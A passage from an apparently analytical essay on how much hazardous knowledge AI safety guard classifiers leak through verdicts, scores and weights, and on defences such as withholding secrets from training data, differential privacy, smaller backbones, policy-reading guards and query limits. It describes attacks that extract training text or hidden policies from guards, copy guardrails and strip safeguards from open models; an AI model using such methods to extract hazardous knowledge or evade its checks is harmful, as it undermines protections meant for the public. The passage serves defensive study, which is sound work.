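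Suppose someone has 1,000 borderline technical papers, 100 of which a guard's developers used for training. At those rates, the attack would correctly flag 19 of the 100 and mistakenly flag 45 of the other 900, so only about 30% of the flagged papers would be training examples. That is three times better than picking papers at random, but it is still a poor guide to what the developers considered dangerous.

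Morris and colleagues found membership inference easier than extraction in every case they compared. For some models, membership inference scored 0.97 even though they could not extract any passages. The 19% is therefore weak evidence of how much someone who doesn't already have the documents could extract from a guard.

### Cost and trust

Suppose the rival bakery wants a 50-token passage from the secret recipe card, and its own language model needs 3 bits per token on average to predict it. The passage contains 150 bits that the rival lacks. Given the text before the passage, an unfiltered generator that has memorised the card with $p_z = 50\%$ would write it in two attempts on average. Each guard verdict carries at most one bit, so the rival would need at least 150 verdicts, even with ideal questions. If the guard reacts only to the topic, no number of verdicts would be enough.

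A weakly memorised passage is harder to use than a strongly memorised one, which is recognisable because the generator repeats the same words across attempts. At $p_z = 0.1\%$, a generator writes the passage about once in 1,000 attempts, and Cooper and colleagues point out that nothing would show which of the thousand outputs was the real text. They add that other ways of choosing the words can sometimes recover such a passage in one attempt.

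But genuine training text can be wrong, and so can an answer in the generator's own words. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's model scored 49% on a test of correcting errors in laboratory protocols. On a harder test of virology troubleshooting, it scored 29%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. A beginner who relied on the model would get many wrong answers and might not recognise them.

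Still, a person can ask a generator to explain a step, or repeat a question and compare the answers. Someone who reconstructs text from a guard can't do either, and the text's high score may only mean that the search found one of the guard's mistakes, as happened with many of the reconstructed faces.

The table compares guard classifiers with generators at each access level. A generator's text corresponds to a classifier's verdict, and the probability it gives each token corresponds to a classifier's score.

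| What an outsider sees | Guard | Unfiltered generator |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts or written text | At most one bit per query, mostly about the topic | Whole answers and sometimes long memorised passages, unless it refuses |
| Scores or token probabilities | A few bits per query, and a hint of whether a known text was in the training data | The same text, plus a measure of how well the model has memorised it |
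| Weights | Text on the right topic, guesses at a missing word and, with a generative backbone, possibly a working generator | All of the above, with nobody to monitor the queries and refusals that fine-tuning can remove |

Releasing the weights affects leakage more for a guard than for a generator. A generator already outputs text through its interface, so releasing its weights mainly removes obstacles to extracting hazardous knowledge. A guard's interface reveals little besides the label, but someone with the weights can bypass it entirely.

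### When a guard is the greater risk

The guard's advantage shrinks most if it has a large generative backbone trained on unfiltered data and an attacker gets its weights. Extracting the backbone's knowledge may then take little work. Ma and colleagues found that further training brought back memorised text that the chat version of Llama 3.1 no longer recited, and that changes to a tiny fraction of the weights were responsible.

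Such a guard might also refuse less than the chat model it came from. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a previously fairly safe model. If a developer used such a guard to protect a filtered generator and then lost the guard's weights, the attacker would have roughly what the filtering was meant to keep from them.

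A guard's leakage can also be worse than any generator's if its developers trained it on documents that exist nowhere else, such as unpublished research or the bakery's recipe card. No public generator could have learned them, so even a small leak would reveal information that wasn't public before.

Membership inference is no threat here, because the attacker would already need to have the documents. The remaining routes work poorly on text. Even when only one word was missing from a sentence, Mix and Match (Elmahdy and Salem) usually left hundreds of candidates. But a developer with only a few secret documents might increase the leakage by repeating them during training. When Hughes and colleagues included four copies of each training document, their attack's score on borderline examples rose by 0.14 on average and reached 0.955 in the worst case. The score measures membership rather than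 recoverable text, but the increase shows that the copies left a stronger trace.

Scorers that grade correctness are a more serious exception, and they already exist as tools for testing models. Krishna and colleagues used a benchmark in which a language model grades long answers about 11 real laboratory protocols against a marking scheme. A marking scheme for dangerous tasks would be hazardous even without a model, because it has to describe what a good answer contains. If the scheme marked each step separately, someone with access only to the marks could correct an answer one step at a time, as in the bakery example where each setting affects the score.

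A scorer like that is most dangerous in combination with a capable generator. Say a generator answers a baking question correctly three times in ten. With a perfect grader to choose among five independent attempts, the rival would get a correct answer $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and grading can't help with a question the generator never gets right. Gekhman and colleagues measured a much smaller gain, a 12% improvement in accuracy, when they used a probe to pick among a model's answers.

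An ordinary open guard adds much less to the same generator, because it scores the topic and a capable generator can already stay on topic. The guard would mainly help an attacker practise evasion.

### If the knowledge is already available

How much a leak matters also depends on what people can get elsewhere. Nova 2.0 Lite scored about 82% on WMDP-Bio, where always picking the longest answer gets 46%, and 71% on the equivalent chemistry test. Krishna and colleagues call these scores typical of frontier language models. Nova 2.0 Lite is a closed model, so its scores are only a point of comparison for open ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open models were 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds, open models have probably reached similar scores by now, except where their developers filtered the data. OpenAI's worst-case tests of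 gpt-oss are consistent with this, since the model added little to the risk from open models already available.

High scores on these tests don't mean that a model can guide someone through a whole procedure. Amazon also commissioned a study with nearly 800 participants, which found the model below the company's risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The study found a meaningful improvement in planning radiological attacks, and Amazon strengthened its filters in that area. So open models may already have most of the facts that a guard could leak but lack some of what a beginner would need.

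Anyone looking for those facts has little reason to attack a guard. Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially switch off any external filter that comes with an open model, and that people have deliberately removed the safeguards from thousands of open models. Asking one of those models is easier than using any extraction method described so far.

If every developer filtered its training data, a guard that leaks a complete procedure would matter more, but the toy model by Sharma and colleagues gives a different result for a guard that leaks fragments. Suppose a process has ten steps, each of which works with probability 0.95 with instructions and 0.05 without, and a guard leaks the instructions for one step.

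| Steps explained by other sources | Success without the leak | Success with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60% | 60% |
| The other nine | 3% | 60% |
| None | About 1 in 10 trillion | About 2 in a trillion |

The leak matters most when the person is missing only the step it supplies. It adds nothing if other sources already cover everything, and little if they cover nothing. Removing only the most sensitive details from public models could therefore make a guard's fragments more valuable, while very thorough filtering could make them less so.

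Very thorough filtering is unlikely to arrive soon. Casper and colleagues find mixed results so far, though filtering whole fields of science seems to work better than filtering narrow topics. Developers also can't recall the unfiltered models they have already released, because people keep their copies. These models will fall behind newer ones in general ability, but the facts in them will stay available, as will the published papers they learned from. Those sources are likely to remain easier to use than a guard for most of what it might leak. The exceptions are material that was never public and a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

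## Reducing what a guard gives away

The surest way to keep a guard from leaking a fact is never to give it that fact. Defences applied later, during training or at the interface, have to hide information the guard already contains.

### Keeping secrets out of the training data

In 2025 Anthropic described a nuclear classifier it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The agency knows far more about nuclear weapons than it is allowed to tell a private company. Its staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier.

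The agency couldn't reveal classified information and Anthropic couldn't hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 from examples the agency supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

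The absence of false alarms in the test is limited evidence that the classifier rarely makes them. All the errors were missed prompts, so the share of concerning prompts in the test must have been about $0.038/0.052$, or 73%. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could still produce none in 80. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

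If a classified detail is not in the list, the examples or the backbone, no extraction method can get it out of the classifier. None of the later defences gives such a strong guarantee. But the classifier may miss a conversation that only someone with the classified details would recognise as dangerous. The published test can't measure how often that happens, because its prompts also had to be shareable.

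The list still reveals what the agency considers a warning sign, which is an attention hazard. US rules treat even small confirmations as a risk. Under the "no comment" policy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), people with authorised access to classified nuclear information may not confirm its classification status or technical accuracy, even when the information is already public. The policy is still in the current online edition (eCFR). The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2015) gives staff guidance on what counts as a comment.

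A guard could break such a policy automatically. Suppose one rumour says the honey cake contains chestnut flour and another says rye. If the guard blocks only the chestnut rumour because it matches the recipe, it confirms that rumour. Blocking any talk of the cake's flour would confirm neither. The NNSA's indicators separate concerning conversations from benign ones, so the classifier's verdicts probably reveal little about whether a technical claim is accurate.

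Nuclear weapons may be an unusually easy case for this approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes in its workshop summary *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. The summary also notes that knowledge harmful on its own is harder to identify in this field than in biology or chemistry. A leaked indicator may therefore do less damage here. But the summary warns that secrecy makes it hard for developers to understand the threats and design good tests, so a developer who receives only shareable material may not know what the guard is missing.

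O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but, "in an abundance of caution", withheld the documents their filter had removed, although these covered only proxy knowledge. Such collections are expensive to make; they cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and tests. WMDP's makers give the biology documents only to researchers who apply for access. A collection of hazardous rather than proxy knowledge might be much harder to assemble.

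A guard's developers can withhold its training documents for the same reason, as Yahoo did with its images. This prevents direct copying but not extraction from the weights. It also protects less if the documents came from a public source, because people can collect them again with a filter designed to remove them.

### Training that limits memorisation

Differential privacy limits how much any single document can affect the finished guard. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, $D$ a training set, and $D'$ the same set with one document added or removed. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible guards,

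$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the document hardly affects which guard training produces, so even someone with the weights can learn very little about that document. Developers usually use a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small probability of failure. At each training step, they shorten any document's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then add random noise before updating the weights.

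Zhou and colleagues report a test of private training on a text generator with planted canaries. The test measured exposure, where $b$ bits means that the model ranks the canary above all but about one in $2^b$ random alternatives. Private training reduced exposure from 31.0 bits (one in two billion) to 2.8 bits (one in seven), but raised the model's loss on new text by 8%. Stopping training early and randomly switching off parts of the network had no effect on exposure, although both were among the changes that defeated Parikh and colleagues' attack on a small classifier.

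The guarantee weakens when documents overlap. If $k$ documents contain the same passage, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The *Deep Ignorance* filter was trained on about four versions of most of its hazardous papers. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor would be about 2.7 for a single document but 55 for a paper and its three rewrites. Developers could avoid this by treating each paper and its rewrites as one record.

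Differential privacy gives almost no protection to facts that appear in thousands of documents. Zhou and colleagues point out that it hides whether a record was used in training but not what the records have in common, and that adding enough noise to hide that too can ruin accuracy. In the bakery's case, it could protect a recipe card that appears once in the training data, but it wouldn't hide the chestnut flour if hundreds of messages mentioned it.

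Differential privacy probably reduces detection mainly on rare subjects. Brown and colleagues proved that for some tasks, an accurate classifier has to memorise the only example it sees from a group, which differential privacy is designed to prevent. A guard trained this way might do well on common kinds of hazardous text but miss an obscure kind for which its developers had only one document.

Other methods add a penalty for carrying too much information from the input to the output. The simplest has the form

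$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta\, I(X; \hat{Y}),$$

where $I(X; \hat{Y})$ is the number of bits that the output $\hat{Y}$ reveals about the input $X$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A classifier's output has to reveal something about the input, so the penalty can conflict with its task. A later method applies the penalty to the network's internal features instead, and rewards features for being related to the label.

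The table shows results that Zhou and colleagues collected for face classifiers. The experiments used different attacks and networks, so the rows don't show which methods work better.

| Change to training or design | Success of inversion | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise dependence of features on the input | More than 29% lower | About 6% lower |
| Freeze the early layers after public pretraining | 39% lower | About 5.6% lower |
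| Train with negative label smoothing, which alters the target labels | 80.0% lower | About 3.4% lower |
| Remove the connections that skip layers in the network's last stage | From 83.0% to 58.7% | From 94.9% to 92.4% |
| Restrict features to fewer independent directions | From 82.2% to 13.0% | From 98.2% to 97.1% |

Some of these gains are fragile. The last method's protection almost disappeared at 512 dimensions, where inversion succeeded 77.8% of the time, and newer attacks have challenged negative label smoothing. Smith and colleagues' results with adapted searches are a reason to distrust any defence tested only against standard attacks. The results on robustness and invertibility suggest that some methods may also work by making the classifier easier to fool.

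Freezing early layers would be the easiest method to try on a guard, because developers already start from a pretrained backbone. It would keep hazardous training examples from changing those layers, but they would still hold whatever they learned in pretraining. Penalties on features might remove detail that a guard needs to recognise riddles and code words. Nobody has reported these trade-offs for weapons guards.

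### Smaller or filtered backbones

A smaller backbone can store fewer hazardous facts, and it may lose little accuracy as a guard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for guards with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. In the first test in the table, an answer counts as correct only if the guard applies all of several policies correctly.

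| Test | Larger guard | Smaller guard |
|---|---|---|
| Several policies at once | 46.3% | 43.6% |
| Moderation examples from 2022 (F1) | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 14.2% | 7.2% |

The smaller guard answered half as many factual questions correctly as the larger one but classified text almost as well. The tests covered general moderation and general facts, so the gap in classification might be wider for disguised technical material. Still, the result suggests that much of the knowledge in a large backbone is unnecessary for classification.

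The same evaluations show that a backbone loses little knowledge when it becomes a guard. The original gpt-oss models scored 16.8% and 6.7% on the factual questions, close to the scores of the guards made from them. This fits the BERT experiments, in which fine-tuning left much of the model's knowledge in place. The choice of backbone therefore matters more than guard training for limiting the hazardous knowledge in a guard.

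OpenAI had filtered the backbone's pretraining data, and it trained the guards without any additional biological or cybersecurity data. From this it concluded that its worst-case tests of gpt-oss also applied to the guards. That reasoning is sound as far as new knowledge goes, but it wouldn't hold for a guard fine-tuned on thousands of hazardous papers.

Even smaller guards can do well. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes one with 4 billion parameters that scored 90.3 on a combined set of moderation tests, level with a general model of 26 billion and just behind a guard of 20 billion, which scored 90.5. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller guard could still store about 1.8 gigabytes, so reducing a guard's size limits its knowledge less reliably than filtering does. But a filtered guard may struggle to tell harmless questions within the subject from dangerous ones, as Rathi and Radford's medical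 models suggest.

### Guards that read a policy

A conventional guard has to infer the rule behind its training labels from thousands of examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy and the text to judge, reason about how the policy applies, and then give a verdict. Developers can therefore change the policy without retraining the guard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company developed the approach in an internal tool by rewarding a model for matching the judgements of human experts.

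This removes much of the reason to train a guard on hazardous documents. Someone who steals the weights gets a model that can apply rules in general, plus whatever the backbone knows, but the developer's list of forbidden details stays in a separate file. The bakery could publish its guard's weights and keep the policy that mentions chestnut flour on its server.

Policy-reading guards are less accurate than trained classifiers on some tasks. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier language models and five policy-reading guards, and found all of them far from reliable, particularly when rules depended on one another or defined new concepts. A less detailed policy would reveal less, but the guard would have to infer more.

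They are also slow. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute. For biology, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant text, then sends that text to the reasoning model. The small classifiers only need to recognise the subject, so they don't have to contain much hazardous detail. But if developers train them on hazardous examples, the first stage has the same storage problem.

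The policy can leak too. In chat tests where a user tried to extract hidden instructions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model protected them 99.3% of the time and the smaller one 86.7%, though OpenAI doesn't recommend using either model for chat. An outsider who sees only verdicts can't read the policy in a reply, but can still work out parts of it by testing different texts. Exposing the model's written reasoning is riskier because it may repeat the rule that led to the verdict.

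Some newer guards write out less of their reasoning. *LPG* (2026) describes one that does part of its reasoning in compressed internal states to save time. This could leave less text to leak, but developers also rely on written reasoning to find out why a guard made a mistake.

An outsider who has the guard's weights can replace its policy. A rival bakery, for example, could prompt the guard to flag recipes with the wrong oven temperature, so that it detects errors instead of topics. How well this works depends on what the backbone knows, so a filtered backbone limits the risk. If the backbone is already public, the guard gives the rival little extra, because the rival could ask the backbone the same question.

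### Limiting what outsiders see

Showing verdicts instead of scores hides small differences between texts that a guard confidently blocks. Suppose the bakery's guard gives a honey cake recipe an average score of 0.993, or a raw number of about 5, and rewording shifts that number with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is 0.5 and the shifts follow a bell curve, only about one wording in three million gets through. Since nearly every wording is blocked, the verdicts don't show the rival which oven temperature scores higher.

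Hiding scores protects less near the threshold. A rival could mix the recipe with harmless text until the guard blocks it about half the time, which would make each verdict informative again. Verdicts alone can also be enough, as in Han and colleagues' comparison on face classifiers, where the verdict-only search did nearly as well as the best search with scores. Hiding scores therefore does more for a guard that classifies confidently by topic than it did for those face classifiers.

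Rounding scores is a compromise between returning them in full and hiding them. A score with one decimal place has 11 possible values and carries at most about 3.5 bits, compared with 6.7 bits for two decimal places. For example, scores of 0.993 and 0.996 both become 1.0. But rounding can't be safer than hiding the scores altogether, because a search that succeeds with verdicts will also succeed with rounded scores that reveal those verdicts.

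Developers can also alter the scores to mislead an inversion program. One method covered by Zhou and colleagues smooths a face classifier's scores before release. It roughly quadrupled the error of the reconstructed images, from 0.0114 to 0.0448, and lowered accuracy by less than 0.4%. Another adds carefully chosen noise without changing the label, so accuracy stays the same, but it lost much of its benefit when the attacker adapted to it. Neither method protects a guard whose weights are public, because an outsider can compute the original scores.

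Explanations deserve at least as much caution as scores. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments on networks that classify the members of a graph, such as people connected by friendships. Gradient-based explanations revealed the most about the private connections, although they were not very useful as explanations. Adding random changes to the explanations made the attack no better than guessing.

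If a guard highlighted the words that caused a block, outsiders would get something like its input gradient without having the weights. Highlighting "chestnut flour" might help the bakery's customers, but it would also help the rival. Without any explanation, however, honest users can't tell why the guard blocked them or how to correct a false alarm. Naming a broad category, such as "confidential recipe", gives them some help and reveals much less than highlighting the words.

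Query limits cap how much information a guard can leak when outsiders see only its verdicts. An account that can make 100 queries a day can learn at most 100 bits a day about the guard. The 16,000 queries that Kahla and colleagues used for some faces would take 160 days, and the 800,000 queries in the oven temperature example would take 22 years. Someone with many accounts could go faster, but a large campaign produces unusual traffic that the operator may notice.

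Limits do less to protect the guard's decision boundary. Ten well-chosen queries were enough to find the bakery's secret ingredient, and Yao and colleagues copied commercial guardrails cheaply. Zhou and colleagues consider it an open question whether operators can detect inversion queries without inconveniencing ordinary users.

All of these measures fail if someone steals the weights. A guard that runs on a phone or laptop is harder to protect than one on a company's servers, because the device's owner controls it. Protected hardware can help, but an attacker may still extract the parameters. A developer whose guard contains real secrets therefore has good reason to keep it on a server and secure its weights as carefully as a generator's, even if the guard is much smaller.

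Outside testing doesn't require making everything public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave trusted US and British government testers direct access to classifier scores and detailed content policies.

### Whether to release a guard

Open guards let people without a large laboratory's resources protect their own products, and let researchers find weaknesses that the developer missed. Vinay Rao is chief technology officer of ROOST, an organisation that works on open safety tools and helped test gpt-oss-safeguard. He argues that organisations should be free to study, modify and use critical safety technology. *AdaGuard* benefited from this openness, since its comparison with WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and others relied on models that anyone can run. A closed guard's operator can publish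 test results, but outsiders have more trouble checking them or investigating new questions.

The strongest argument against release is that nobody can undo it. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which the company rolled back after a faulty update in April 2025, with its open gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads. A developer who discovers that a closed guard leaks its training text can replace it, but people who had downloaded an open guard would keep their copies and could search them indefinitely and unmonitored.

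Shipping a guard alongside an open-weight generator makes the choice harder. Casper and colleagues call these external filters very valuable to release, even though anyone with the generator can easily switch them off. The filters are useful to people who want the protection. If a company builds a public chatbot from the generator and keeps the guard in place, the chatbot's users can't remove it. But someone who downloads both models for a harmful purpose can remove the guard and then examine it.

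Someone who extracts knowledge from the guard gains almost nothing if the developers built it from the filtered generator and trained it without hazardous documents. OpenAI's open guards are close to this case. The gain may be large if the developers started from an unfiltered model, or trained the guard on the documents they had removed from the generator's data.

A developer in that position could release a less knowledgeable guard for general use and run the more sensitive one only on its own servers. People who deploy the open generator themselves would then have weaker protection against disguised text. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a guard trained on material that was never public, because a leak cannot be undone, while a false alarm or a missed riddle affects one conversation at a time. The case for keeping a guard closed is much weaker if it was trained on synthetic examples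 and public facts.
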